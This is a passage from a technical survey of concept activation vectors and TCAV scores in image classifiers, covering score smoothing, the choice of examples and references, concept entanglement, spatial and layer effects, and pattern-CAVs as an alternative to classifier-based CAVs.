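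$$\tau = \sqrt{\frac{1.0^2}{50} + \frac{1.2^2}{50}} \approx 0.221.$$

Ordinary TCAV counts this input as 1. With $\kappa = 1$, α-TCAV counts it as $\Phi(0.905) \approx 0.82$.

Schnoor and colleagues single out two values of $\kappa$. The first is $\kappa = 1$, which they call the calibrated choice. With this value, if sensitivities are normally distributed and the analyst has no prior expectation about the sign, $p$ is the posterior probability that the sensitivity is positive under the average CAV, taken over repeated draws from the same sources of pictures. In the example, the analyst can be 82% sure that this zebra photograph would have a positive sensitivity without sampling noise.

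The other value is $\kappa = 1/\sqrt{s-1}$, which gives the same expected score as multi-run TCAV with the examples divided into $s$ batches. For five batches, $\kappa$ is 0.5, and the input in the example counts as about 0.67. This choice is more cautious because each of the five batches has only a fifth of the examples, so its CAV is noisier.

Even with the calibrated choice, the average over a class can be ambiguous. A class score of 0.6 could mean that 60% of the inputs are clearly positive and 40% clearly negative, or that every input is uncertain and leans slightly positive. An analyst would have to look at the individual values to tell the two apart.

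### One weak effect under each score

A comparison on a single input shows what the methods do with the same examples. Let $N$ now stand for all the examples used, from both sets, and suppose that the effect is positive but weak, with $\sqrt{N}\mu/\sigma = 0.4$. The expected contributions of this input are

$$\Phi(0.4) \approx 0.655, \qquad \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.4}{\sqrt{5}}\right) \approx 0.571, \qquad \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.4}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.611$$

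for ordinary TCAV, multi-run TCAV with five batches, and the calibrated α-TCAV. The table adds the variance across repeated draws and the mean squared error. The error is measured against a target of 1, because the underlying sensitivity is positive.

| Score for the input | Expected value | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV, one CAV from all the examples | 0.655 | 0.226 | 0.345 |
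| Multi-run TCAV, five batches | 0.571 | 0.049 | 0.233 |
| α-TCAV, matching five batches | 0.571 | 0.031 | 0.215 |
| α-TCAV, calibrated | 0.611 | 0.078 | 0.229 |

Ordinary TCAV has the highest expected value, but each run gives either 0 or 1, so it also has by far the largest variance. Splitting the examples into five batches removes most of that variance and pulls the expected value towards 0.5. The matching version of α-TCAV has the same expected value with about a third less variance.

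This reduction extends beyond the example. The multi-run score depends partly on how the examples fall into batches. Schnoor and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the matching version equals the multi-run score averaged over that random batching, with the full-sample CAV held fixed, so its variance is never larger than that of the multi-run score. For an input with no underlying effect, its variance is 0.67 times that of the multi-run score with two batches and approaches 0.64 times with many. The proof assumes normally distributed activations and a known amount of noise, but in practice the analyst has to estimate the noise from the same examples.

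### Several runs or one large one

Wenkmann and Garreau recommend that analysts who need a stable CAV, for instance to steer a model or remove a bias, use the difference of means and put as many references as possible into one run. Analysts who need a stable TCAV score should instead divide the references among several runs of modest size and average the results. When they split 2,000 random pictures into varying numbers of subsets in their image experiment, the variance of the average score fell as the number of subsets rose. If the runs are independent and the variance of a single score has levelled off, averaging $s$ runs divides the variance by $s$.

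Schnoor and colleagues object that, when the total number of examples is fixed, the variance of a single run increases with the number of batches, because each CAV is trained on fewer examples and is therefore noisier. They recommend using all the examples for one CAV and smoothing the score.

The papers disagree partly because they measure different things. Wenkmann and Garreau look at how much the average score varies between repetitions. Schnoor and colleagues also count how far its expected value lies from the target, which matters a lot for clear effects. With $\sqrt{N}\mu/\sigma = 2$ instead of 0.4, ordinary TCAV with one CAV and the calibrated α-TCAV both have a mean squared error of about 0.023. Splitting the same examples into five batches raises the error of ordinary TCAV to about 0.065, because some of the smaller batches give the wrong sign. Splitting only helps when effects are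 weak, and an analyst does not know in advance which inputs have weak effects. Errors in opposite directions can partly cancel when the analyst averages over a class, so the gap in the final score may be smaller.

They also split different sets of examples. Wenkmann and Garreau divide only the references and use all the concept examples in every run, as Kim and colleagues did. The model of Schnoor and colleagues divides both sets among the batches. With 50 striped pictures and five batches, each CAV gets only ten striped pictures, so splitting looks more harmful than it is in the usual procedure.

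When random pictures are easy to get, an analyst may not have to divide a fixed number of them among runs. Each run can use a fresh set of 300 references, so adding runs lowers the variance without making any individual CAV noisier. Schnoor and colleagues accept this but point out that it needs many more examples and more computing time. Their objection applies mainly where references are scarce, as with medical images that an expert has to label.

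An analyst who keeps the sign count is safer using several runs, because a single run doesn't show how noisy the score is. The argument for using one CAV depends on replacing the sign count with a smooth score. Wenkmann and Garreau suggest future work on building stability into the score.

### Whether the concept examples count as random

The standard error in α-TCAV includes a term for the concept examples, $s_C^2/n_C$. Wenkmann and Garreau leave this term out because they treat the concept examples as fixed. If the examples are 50 striped pictures, for example, they assume the analyst is asking only about those 50. Schnoor and colleagues treat the 50 pictures as a random sample from a larger population of striped pictures.

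In the earlier example, the two assumptions lead to different levels of confidence. Suppose that the analyst adds references without limit and the sensitivity stays at 0.20. If the concept examples are fixed, the standard error shrinks to zero, and the calibrated score for the input rises to 1. If they are a random draw, the standard error cannot fall below

$$\sqrt{\frac{1.0^2}{50}} \approx 0.141,$$

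and the score stops at $\Phi(1.41) \approx 0.92$. The remaining doubt is about whether another 50 striped pictures would have given the same sign, and only more concept examples can reduce it.

The same limit applies to multi-run TCAV, because every run uses the same striped pictures. An analyst who wants to generalise beyond those pictures should therefore treat them as a random sample. In a separate experiment, Wenkmann and Garreau varied the number of concept examples and found that larger sets gave more stable CAVs.

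The standard error still leaves out the choice of source, such as fabrics instead of animals.

### A stable answer to a different question

Schnoor and colleagues ran into this problem in their experiment on CUB, a dataset of bird photographs labelled with species and visible attributes. They kept a network's internal representations fixed and trained a classifier on top of them with three random seeds. They tested ten attributes and ten classes of bird with 40, 160 and 400 examples, and computed 250 CAVs by the difference of means at every setting. The multi-run version used five equal batches, so each batch had only eight examples at the smallest setting. They chose the attributes by how many examples were available, before looking at any TCAV results.

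To judge the scores, they used separate sets of photographs to build two benchmarks for the sign of each input's sensitivity. The pooled benchmark contrasts all the birds that have the attribute with all those that lack it. The species-balanced benchmark makes this contrast within each species and averages the results, giving each species equal weight.

The two can differ because attributes are more common in some species than in others. Suppose that 90% of gulls and 10% of sparrows in a set of photographs have grey wings, and that the set has equally many of each. Let $\delta$ be the difference that grey wings make to the activations, and let $\mu_G$ and $\mu_S$ be the mean activations of gulls and sparrows without grey wings. The pooled contrast is then

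$$(0.9\mu_G + 0.1\mu_S + \delta) - (0.1\mu_G + 0.9\mu_S) = \delta + 0.8(\mu_G - \mu_S).$$

The contrast within species is just $\delta$. A CAV trained on the pooled photographs would represent grey wings plus most of the difference between a gull and a sparrow.

Schnoor and colleagues scored each method with the Brier score, the average squared difference between an input's score and its benchmark sign (1 for positive, 0 for negative). A perfect method gets 0, and one that always outputs 0.5 gets 0.25. They counted only inputs whose benchmark value was more than 2.576 standard errors from zero, so that its sign was clear.

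The results largely agreed with the theory. The variability of the CAVs fell roughly as $1/N$, while the variance of the class scores fell more slowly. Ordinary TCAV was the most variable method throughout. The version of α-TCAV that matches the multi-run mean had the lowest variance, and its error for whole classes was close to that of multi-run TCAV. The calibrated version had the best Brier score against the pooled benchmark.

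The matching version was more reliable than the calibrated one when measured against the species-balanced benchmark. With more examples, some of the smoothed scores moved slightly further from that benchmark. The extra photographs brought the CAV closer to the pooled contrast, including the part that came from species. With 40 examples, sampling noise had partly hidden this difference.

Smoothing hardly changed which concepts ranked highest. The matching version ranked concepts almost identically to multi-run TCAV, and the calibrated version ranked them almost identically to ordinary TCAV. However, switching between the pooled and the balanced contrast often changed the share of positive inputs considerably. For well-separated concepts in this dataset, the selection of photographs affected the result more than the method of turning the CAV into a score.

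## The case that the examples decide what is measured

The bird photographs fit the broader view that changing the concept examples changes what TCAV measures. Adding a thousand more images of striped fabric will make the estimate for striped fabric more precise, but the result still won't measure the network's sensitivity to striped animals.

The difference of means makes the point exact. According to *Concept Activation Vectors*, its expected value is the concept mean minus the reference mean, however many examples the analyst uses. Adding examples only reduces the scatter around that value (roughly as $1/N$ for the references, as Wenkmann and Garreau found). Suppose that two analysts share the same references but draw $n$ concept examples each from two sources, $A$ and $B$. The expected squared distance between their CAVs is

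$$\mathbb{E}\,\|v_A - v_B\|^2 = \|\mu_A - \mu_B\|^2 + \frac{\text{tr}(\Sigma_A) + \text{tr}(\Sigma_B)}{n},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean activation of each source and $\text{tr}(\Sigma)$ its total variance. In the earlier example, striped fabrics had a mean of $(1.6, 1.8)$ and striped animals a mean of $(1.8, 1.6)$, so the first term is 0.08. If the variances within each source add up to 2, the second term is also 0.08 at $n = 50$, and half of the expected squared distance is noise. With 5,000 examples per analyst, the noise term falls to 0.0008. About 99% of what remains is the difference between fabrics and animals.

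### One model explained with two datasets

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) supported this concern by explaining the same model with two datasets of labelled objects, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images). The model was a ResNet18 network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and corn fields. The paper compared three explanation methods, only one of which was TCAV.

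The simplest method, Baseline, fits a logistic regression that predicts the model's output from the labels of the objects in each picture, then reports the objects with the largest coefficients. For the corn-field class, it reported field, plant, sky and streetlight when using ADE20k, and tire, sky, dog, water and signboard when using Pascal. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images but 0.5% of ADE20k's. Baseline does not use the network's activations, so this result shows how labels and predictions correlate in each dataset and is not evidence about CAVs.

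The second method, NetDissect, labels each neuron with the concept whose position in the pictures best overlaps the neuron's activity. Ramaswamy and colleagues report that 60 of 123 neurons got very different labels from the two datasets, ADE20k and Pascal, while the supplement to *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* gives the number as 69. One neuron was labeled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Only 7 of the 69 neurons responded strongly to both of their labels, so neurons that detect several things explain little of the disagreement. Part of the cause may be that a dataset with hardly any pool tables cannot produce that label.

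For TCAV, the researchers used logistic regression to train CAVs for 32 concepts at the network's second-to-last layer. The table shows six of them. The AUC is the percent chance that a CAV ranks a random picture with the concept above a random picture without it, so guessing would score 50.

| Concept | AUC, ADE20k | AUC, Pascal | Cosine similarity of the two CAVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 96.6 | 93.0 | 0.267 |
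| Person | 92.2 | 92.1 | 0.253 |
| Car | 96.9 | 90.3 | 0.147 |
| Chair | 90.5 | 89.6 | 0.034 |
| Sofa | 95.9 | 91.2 | −0.009 |
| Rock | 92.6 | 82.8 | −0.024 |
| Mean of all 32 | 92.0 | 88.1 | 0.087 |

The paper's text gives the mean similarity as 0.078, but the 32 values in the supplement average about 0.087. With either figure, the two CAVs for a typical concept are nearly at right angles (about 85 degrees). The CAVs for two different concepts, "sink" and "toilet", were more similar (0.44) in the tests by Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, though those tests used another network and smaller training sets.

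Sampling noise alone is unlikely to explain such low values. Chairs appear in 16.7% of ADE20k's images and 13.5% of Pascal's. Training uses 60% of each dataset, which includes roughly 2,000 chair images from ADE20k and 800 from Pascal, far more than most TCAV analysts collect. The rates are also close, so a difference in how common chairs are can't be the main cause either.

Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal on a bed and little of the room, while ADE20k's show the whole room. Changing the dataset also changed both the concept examples and the references used to compute the CAV, because the references were the pictures without the concept in the same dataset. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of changing the pictures with chairs from the effect of changing the pictures without them.

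These numbers have two further limits as evidence. Ramaswamy and colleagues did not report the similarity between CAVs from two halves of the same dataset, which would have shown how much disagreement to expect from noise. A logistic regression's direction also depends on how the activations vary together, so two CAVs can point in different directions and still rank many pictures in a similar order.

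They also compared CAVs rather than TCAV scores. At the layer they used, only a linear step remains before the logits, so every input has the same gradient for a given class. As Nicolson and colleagues point out, a single CAV's score at such a layer can only be 0 or 1. The study shows that, in one scene classifier, the CAV's direction changes a great deal with the probe dataset. It does not show how much a TCAV score would change at an earlier layer, where scores can fall between 0 and 1.

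### Concepts that are hard to learn or to recognise

A probe dataset also limits which concepts an analyst can test. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked whether the available concepts are easier to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. Explaining "bedroom" in terms of "bed" assumes that the network can recognise beds and uses them to recognise bedrooms.

Linear classifiers for the concepts were trained on features from a separate ResNet18 and scored by average precision, which falls when pictures without the concept rank above pictures with it. The scores were adjusted to make rare and common concepts comparable. The median was 7.6% for the concepts in Broden, the collection that includes ADE20k and Pascal, and 37.5% for the scene classes. For the CUB bird photographs, it was 2.3% for the attributes and 65.9% for the species.

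They then looked at the concepts chosen by Interpretable Basis Decomposition, a method that splits a prediction into contributions from concept vectors. Each of the ten scene classes they examined had at least one concept that was harder to learn than the class itself. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, while its five concepts ranged from 39.9% for "toilet" to 9.6% for "screen door".

Both results matter for TCAV, though neither comes from it. If a network can't pick out bathtubs, a CAV trained on bathtub pictures probably represents bathrooms in general. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore call learnability necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. The comparison was somewhat unequal, because the scene classifier had been trained for its classes, while some concept classifiers had little more than ten positive examples. Poor learnability also doesn't explain the low similarities between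 the CAVs, since those 32 concepts had high AUCs.

Their user study tested how many concepts people can handle. It used explanations in the Baseline form, a weighted sum of concepts, so its 125 participants never saw a TCAV score. Given 8 concepts to look for in a picture, participants recognised 71.7% of those present, and with 32 they recognised 56.8%. They then used the explanation to choose the model's prediction from four classes. They were correct about 64% of the time regardless of the number of concepts, compared with 60.0% for people who saw only example pictures. Most preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts. The study bears on TCAV only indirectly. If people overlook concepts that are present, some of the pictures an analyst chooses as references may contain the concept too.

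### A dataset with known answers

On real photographs, nobody knows for certain what a network uses, so nobody can be sure whether a surprising score is right. Nicolson and colleagues built a synthetic dataset, Elements, to reduce this uncertainty. Each image contains four objects, and the researchers control the colour, shape, texture, size, brightness and position of each one. The simple version has three colours, four shapes and three textures. The classes are combinations, such as "striped triangles", and an image belongs to a class if at least one of its objects fits.

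All four objects in the concept examples for "red" are red, while their shapes and textures vary as much as the dataset allows. The references are random images from the same dataset.

The researchers used Elements to study entanglement, where a CAV for one concept also responds to another. They trained a network on each of three versions of the dataset:

- In the independent version, any colour can go with any shape.
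- In the one-way version, only triangles can be red, but triangles can also be green or blue.
- In the locked version, every red object is a triangle and every triangle is red.

The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive association in the independent version and a small one in the one-way version. In the locked version, they were almost as similar to each other as repeated CAVs for the same concept.

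### How "red" comes to include "triangle"

A simplified network shows why this happens. Suppose it has one activation for each attribute, equal to the share of objects in the image with that attribute. Suppose also that all permitted pairs of colour and shape are equally common.

In the independent version, a random image has an expected red share of $1/3$ and a triangle share of $1/4$. A concept example for "red" has a red share of 1 and the same triangle share of $1/4$. The difference of means is $2/3$ for red and zero for triangle, as the analyst intended.

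The one-way version permits nine pairs: red triangles, plus green and blue in all four shapes. Random images now have an average red share of $1/9$ and a triangle share of $1/3$. The analyst still collects "red things", but every object in those examples is now a red triangle, so both shares are 1. The CAV has an entry of $8/9$ for red and $2/3$ for triangle.

| Dataset and references | Entry for red | Entry for triangle |
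|---|---|---|
| Independent, random references | 0.67 | 0 |
| One-way, random references | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| One-way, green and blue triangles as references | 1 | 0 |
| Locked, random references | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Only the references change in the third row. Both sets are now all triangles, so shape cancels out and the CAV captures only colour. In the locked version, this fix needs images of triangles that aren't red, which the network never saw in training. With random references, the locked version gives "red" and "triangle" exactly the same CAV, and adding more examples can't separate them.

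The real network's CAVs in the one-way version were less similar than this arithmetic suggests. Nicolson and colleagues trained linear classifiers, which can give more weight to whichever attribute separates the sets best. The mixture still affected the TCAV scores for "striped triangles". In the independent version, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers, but in the one-way version "red" had high scores too, although colour is not part of the class's definition.

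The researchers regard the score for "red" as misleading. Striped triangles appeared in 2,374 of 5,000 test images, and the network missed none of them, so it didn't need red to find them. Red may still have contributed. In the one-way version, a red striped object is always a triangle, so a network could use red as extra evidence without making any mistakes. Testing the network on images of striped red circles, which the training data excluded, would help settle whether it did.

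References also explain a less obvious kind of entanglement. Nicolson and colleagues found that the CAVs for different colours tended to point away from each other, so that "red" also meant "not green" and "not blue". They suggest that the network has learned that an object can have only one colour. The simplified network gives the same result without learning this, because random images contain some green and blue and "red" examples contain none. The cosine similarity between two colour CAVs there is −0.5 with three colours and −0.2 with six, which fits their observation that the effect was weaker in the version of Elements with six colours.

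The same mixing happens in photographs. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the CAVs most similar to the one for "sidewalk" were those for "bicycle", "road" and "hedge". The match with "hedge" makes sense because many of the hedges in the concept examples stand next to a path or road. *ICON decomposition* treats this mixing as a separate problem from instability.

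### The effect of the references on medical concepts

In the skin-cancer test, Nicolson and colleagues changed only the references in a realistic task. They trained a ResNet-50 to detect melanoma and took 70 example images per concept from derm7pt, a different collection of skin-lesion images. Experts had labelled 12 clinical concepts in derm7pt, with labels such as "regular", "irregular" and "absent" for features like streaks and blood vessels.

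Switching from random references to images labelled "absent" raised the accuracy, but it also made the CAVs for opposite concepts unexpectedly similar. The CAV for "regular vascular structures" had a similarity of 0.11 to the CAV for "irregular vascular structures", and a zero or negative similarity to those for all other concepts. This pattern did not appear with random references.

Shared references can cause this on their own. Write the mean activations of the regular, irregular and absent images as $m + a$, $m + b$ and $m + c$, where $m$ is the mean of random images. Suppose that $a$, $b$ and $c$ each have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Against random references, the two CAVs are $a$ and $b$, and their cosine similarity is zero. Against the absent images, they are $a - c$ and $b - c$, and the similarity is

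$$\frac{(a - c)\cdot(b - c)}{\|a - c\|\,\|b - c\|} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}\cdot\sqrt{2}} = 0.5.$$

Both CAVs now include a step away from lesions without the structure.

Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of clinical CAVs could give meaningful TCAV scores. With random references the CAVs were too inaccurate, and with references that lacked the concept, the researchers doubted that the CAVs represented their labels. Yet the scores looked convincing. Many were consistent across layers, and irregular features scored high for the malignant class, as a doctor would expect. The scores were also qualitatively similar for both sets of references. An analyst who judged the CAVs by whether their scores were plausible would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

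This last result also limits the view that the examples decide everything, because the overall results stayed similar after a substantial change of references. The similarity can also be read more mildly. A CAV that contrasts irregular vessels with no vessels should respond partly to the presence of vessels, since that is a large part of the contrast. It can be used to test whether such vessels matter, but not whether their irregularity does. To test irregularity, the analyst would have to contrast irregular vessels with regular ones.

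Someone could exploit the choice of references. *Concept Activation Vectors* describes an attack that manipulates a CAV to push the concept sensitivities of chosen classes towards a chosen sign.

### Where the concept appears in the picture

Position can become part of a concept too. Because analysts usually flatten a layer's grid of activations into one vector, the CAV has a separate entry for every channel at every position. If the stripes in all the concept examples are on the left, the CAV can represent "stripes on the left".

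Nicolson and colleagues show this by computing the length of the CAV's entries at each position, which they call the spatial norm. Positions where this norm is close to zero add almost nothing to the concept sensitivity. They made concept examples for Elements with objects only on the left or only on the right, and for ImageNet they greyed out either the middle or the edges of the photographs. The spatial norms were high roughly where the concept had appeared.

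With ordinary examples, the average norm over many CAVs was uniform, but individual CAVs for "striped" had uneven patterns that changed with each set of references. One run could therefore give extra weight to a corner by chance, which is a reason to average over runs even when the concept examples are well balanced.

Spatial norms also revealed a flaw in the skin-lesion examples. Besides the clinical concepts, the researchers tested three features that shouldn't affect a diagnosis: dark corners, dark borders and rulers in the photograph. The norms for "dark borders" were high mainly at the top of the image. Randomly flipping the images made the classifiers more accurate and produced significant scores at more layers, but changed the norms only slightly.

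Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that CAVs for "building" often relied on the upper corners of the image, possibly as a sign of sky and therefore of an outdoor scene. To address this, they summed each channel over all positions before training the classifier. The resulting CAV has one weight per channel, so it can't distinguish left from right. Summing made the corner pattern much rarer and made TCAV scores more alike across different ways of computing the CAV.

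### The same examples at another layer

The concept examples can stay the same and still define something different at another layer. Nicolson and colleagues call two CAVs consistent if a step along the first, passed through the layers in between, always has the same effect as a step along the second:

$$f(a + v_1) = f(a) + v_2 \quad \text{for all activations } a.$$

Here $f$ is the part of the network between the two layers. They prove that this requires $f$ to be a linear function plus a part that repeats exactly with every step of $v_1$, which is unlikely in a trained network. The common ReLU function breaks the condition because it sets negative values to zero. Raising an activation from 1 to 1.5 raises the output by 0.5, while raising it from −2 to −1.5 leaves the output at zero.

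In the experiments, even a second vector optimised to match the first left some error. Generated pictures suggest what changes between layers. The "car" CAV produced boxy shapes at earlier layers and recognisable parts of cars at later ones.

To measure the effect on TCAV, they took the share $p$ of layers where a concept's score was above the average for random CAVs and computed $|2(p - 0.5)|$. The result is 1 if the score is on the same side of that average in every layer and 0 if the layers split evenly. The mean result was 0.841 for Elements and 0.868 for a set of 16 concepts and six ImageNet classes. Even splits were rare, but 23% of the results for Elements and 14% of those for ImageNet were at or below 0.5. With eight layers, a result of 0.5 means that the score is on one side of the average in six layers and on the other side in two.

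Higher classifier accuracy does not always identify the better layer. For "ruler" in the melanoma model, TCAV indicated a positive influence at one layer and a negative one at another, and the classifier accuracies at the two layers differed by less than one percentage point. The researchers drew no conclusion about rulers.

### What Nicolson and colleagues recommend

Their recommendations follow from the three problems:

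- Create CAVs at several layers instead of one, because each layer may represent a different aspect of the concept.
- Compare the CAVs of related concepts and check that the similarities make sense. Opposites such as "regular" and "irregular" should not be each other's closest match. Even then, a high score may come from an entangled concept.
- Look at the spatial norms and compare them with where the concept should appear.

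They reviewed papers that applied CAVs to medical images and standard vision datasets, and found that almost none had checked for these effects. The exceptions were the papers that used CAVs at several layers.

These checks can expose a poor CAV, but they don't show which examples to use. The similarity check also requires the analyst to know which concepts should be related. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) proposes repairing the CAVs of correlated concepts by making them orthogonal after training. This requires labels for every concept involved and assumes that the concepts should be independent. If a network represents skies as partly blue, making the CAVs for "sky" and "blue" orthogonal would misrepresent the network.

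### Using the dependence on purpose

If the examples decide what TCAV measures, an analyst can choose them to measure something more specific. Nicolson and colleagues did this to test translation invariance, which means that a network responds to a concept the same way wherever it appears. They trained a network with classes such as "striped triangles on the left" and built separate CAVs for stripes on the left and stripes on the right. For that class, "striped left" and "triangle left" had high scores, while the scores for the versions on the right often did not differ from those of random CAVs. The network's response depended on position, as the definition of the class requires.

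They also found ImageNet classes, including "anemone fish", where a concept scored above the random average in either the middle or the edges of the picture and below it in the other. A vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, gave similar but weaker results in a preliminary test. An analyst who treated position as a nuisance and averaged over it would miss these effects.

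The choice of reference examples can also make the question more specific. Suppose that rulers are more common in photographs of melanomas than in photographs of harmless moles. If the analyst trains the CAV to separate all pictures with rulers from all pictures without them, it will also capture some of the difference between melanomas and harmless moles. Using only melanoma pictures, with and without rulers, removes most of that difference. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends this approach for isolating shortcuts, which are features that a network relies on because they happen to accompany the right answer. A CAV for the shortcut alone usually requires training pictures that all come from one class.

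A CAV trained on melanomas with and without rulers may not describe how the network represents a ruler beside a harmless mole, so the analyst should report the contrast with the score, for example "rulers, among melanomas" instead of just "rulers".

### Whether to match the training data

Ramaswamy and colleagues advise choosing a probe dataset with a distribution similar to that of the model's training data. They acknowledge that this is hard to do because few large datasets have concept labels.

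To measure the mismatch, they retrained only the last layer of their scene classifier on each probe dataset, using the original model's predictions as the targets. Accuracy was 75.7% with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal, compared with 89.3% for a model trained and probed on CUB bird photographs. They treat these numbers as upper limits on how much of the model an explanation from each dataset could account for. Dataset size may explain some of the gap, since Pascal has only about 28 pictures per scene class and ADE20k about 54.

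Matching the datasets helps when they differ in ways unrelated to the concept. If the network learned from whole rooms, close-ups of people on beds may produce activations that rarely occur when it classifies bedrooms. A CAV trained on those close-ups describes a contrast that plays little part in the network's usual classifications. For the same reason, an analyst should match cameras, lighting and resolution as closely as possible.

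Matching the probe dataset to the training data can hide a failure when the training data contain a misleading correlation. In the locked version of Elements, a perfectly matched probe dataset has only red triangles, so "red" and "triangle" get the same CAV. Held-out accuracy would still look excellent, because the held-out images have the same correlation. The same would happen with a medical model trained on images from a hospital that uses a ruler only when photographing suspicious lesions. Ramaswamy and colleagues don't insist on labelling the original training set, and they warn that doing so may lead to overfitting.

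A sensible compromise is to match the training data in everything except the correlation suspected of affecting the score. For the melanoma model, the examples would be photographs from the same kind of camera, with rulers equally common among melanomas and harmless moles. The analyst can then compute the score with this balanced set and with the fully matched one. If the two scores agree, the correlation probably had little effect. If "ruler" scores high with the matched set but near the random average with the balanced one, the high score probably came from the lesions that appear with rulers.

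Balancing the examples causes another problem when the combinations it adds are rare or absent in the training data. A network that has only seen red triangles may not represent a green triangle's colour and shape separately. A score from such pictures describes how the network behaves on unfamiliar inputs, which matters mainly if the network will encounter them in use.

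## The case for representing concepts differently

Two analysts can use the same striped pictures and the same references but get different scores because one trains a support vector machine and the other takes a difference of means. Several researchers have concluded that part of TCAV's sensitivity comes from reducing the examples to a single direction, usually the perpendicular to a linear boundary.

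An early attempt to improve CAVs kept the linear boundary. In *Adversarial TCAV* (2020), Soni and colleagues measured what share of a concept's pictures a CAV's classifier could find, and how much that share varied with the random references. Their adversarial CAV widens the margin between concept examples and references. For "fins" in VGG16, an image classifier, it raised the share of shark pictures found from about 18% to 77%. To reduce noise from the references, their orthogonal version builds the random side with the Gram-Schmidt process, which makes vectors perpendicular to one another, and averages the resulting classifiers. For "tail" and pictures of cats, it cut the standard deviation of the share found across random seeds from about 21 percentage points to about 6. These figures describe how well a classifier finds the concept, but a classifier can do that well while its weights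 point in the wrong direction for TCAV.

### What a classifier's weights describe

TCAV requires a measure of how the activations change when someone adds stripes to a picture, but a classifier's weights describe how to combine the activations to separate the two sets of pictures. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Navigating Neural Space* that the two can differ a lot. An activation may get a large weight because it carries the concept or because it helps cancel a distractor, their term for any variation unrelated to the concept.

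A layer with two activations is enough to show this. Suppose that adding stripes raises the first activation by 1 and leaves the second unchanged, so the concept direction is $(1, 0)$. Both activations also rise with the picture's brightness, which is unrelated to stripes. Within each set of pictures, let each activation have a variance of 0.6 and the two have a covariance of 0.5.

A classifier that uses only the first activation gets about 74% of pictures right, if the activations are normally distributed and the sets are equally large. It can do better by subtracting 0.83 times the second activation. Stripes don't affect the second activation, so the two sets stay exactly as far apart as before, but most of the brightness cancels:

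$$\text{Var}(a_1 - 0.83\,a_2) = 0.6 - 2(0.83)(0.5) + 0.83^2(0.6) \approx 0.18.$$

Accuracy rises to about 88%. With enough examples, logistic regression converges to the direction $(1, -0.83)$, 40 degrees from the concept direction.

If an input's gradient is $(0.5, 1)$, adding stripes would raise its logit at a rate of 0.5. But the classifier's CAV gives $0.5 - 0.83 = -0.33$, so TCAV counts the input as negative. Collecting more references does not help, because the classifier's CAV would be $(1, -0.83)$ even without sampling noise.

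The units of the activations can also change the measured sensitivity. Pahde and colleagues show that if one activation becomes ten times larger, its entry in the concept direction grows tenfold, while its weight in an unpenalised logistic regression shrinks to a tenth. Suppose the concept direction and the regression weights are both $(1, 1)$, and an input's gradient is $(1, -0.5)$. Both then give a sensitivity of 0.5. Multiplying the first activation by ten and adjusting the next layer to compensate leaves the network's predictions unchanged, but the gradient becomes $(0.1, -0.5)$. The concept direction, now $(10, 1)$, still gives 0.5, but the weights, now $(0.1, 1)$, give $-0.49$.

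### Pattern-CAVs

A classifier predicts the concept label from the activations. Pahde and colleagues instead predict each activation from the label, and they call the result a pattern-CAV. When the label has only two values, the pattern-CAV is the difference of means. This estimator is old, and Wenkmann and Garreau recommend it for its stability, but Pahde and colleagues use it for a new reason, which is that it removes the effect of distractors that vary independently of the concept label. In the brightness example, it gives $(1, 0)$ because brightness averages out in both sets.

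To get a true direction to test this against, the researchers made pairs of pictures that differed only in the concept and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The concepts were a timestamp pasted onto photographs of skin lesions, extra brightness in X-rays of children's hands, and body parts in FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-generated birds. In VGG16, the pattern-CAV was closer to the true direction at all 13 convolutional layers on all three datasets. The classifiers' CAVs were better at separating the pictures, as the argument predicts. As the researchers mislabelled a larger share of the timestamp examples, the classifiers' CAVs quickly got worse, while the pattern-CAV hardly changed.

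They then compared TCAV scores on a version of FunnyBirds in which a single part, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape, defines each class and all the other parts are random. A network can only recognise these birds by that part, so the score for that part should be far from 0.5. With pattern-CAVs, the scores for VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0 were as far from 0.5 as possible. The scores from classifiers were closer to 0.5, even though most of the classifiers were over 90% accurate on new pictures and nearly all of their scores passed the significance test. In ResNet18, every method reached the maximum distance. Scores of 0 and 1 are equally far from 0.5, so the distance alone cannot show that the sign of the sensitivity was right. Maps of the sensitivity across the picture suggest that it was, because the pattern-CAVs gave positive values at the defining part.

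The researchers also used CAVs to correct networks that had learned to treat the timestamp as a sign of melanoma. They retrained each network with a penalty on its sensitivity to the timestamp's CAV, then pasted a timestamp onto every test picture so that a network that still relied on it would do badly.

| Accuracy with a timestamp on every picture | No correction | Best classifier-based CAV | Pattern-CAV |
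|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 28% | 37% | 69% |
| ResNet50 | 51% | 69% | 71% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 55% | 67% | 72% |
| Vision transformer | 67% | 72% | 73% |

The gain was very large in VGG16 and small elsewhere, and it was not statistically significant for ResNet50 and the vision transformer. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, reports that correcting ResNet18 with the pattern-CAV raised accuracy on the timestamped pictures from 54% to 73% but lowered it on clean ones from 84% to 76%. For the brightness concept in the same network, logistic regression did better than the pattern-CAV (74% against 67%). Pahde and colleagues recommend classifiers for a different task, deciding whether a picture contains the concept.

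### Concepts with several clusters

A pattern-CAV still represents a concept as a single direction, and some concepts may not correspond to one. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) gives the example of a network that tells tigers, zebras, lions and cows apart. Its last layers have to make the four animals easy to separate, but its training doesn't require them to represent the two striped animals close together.

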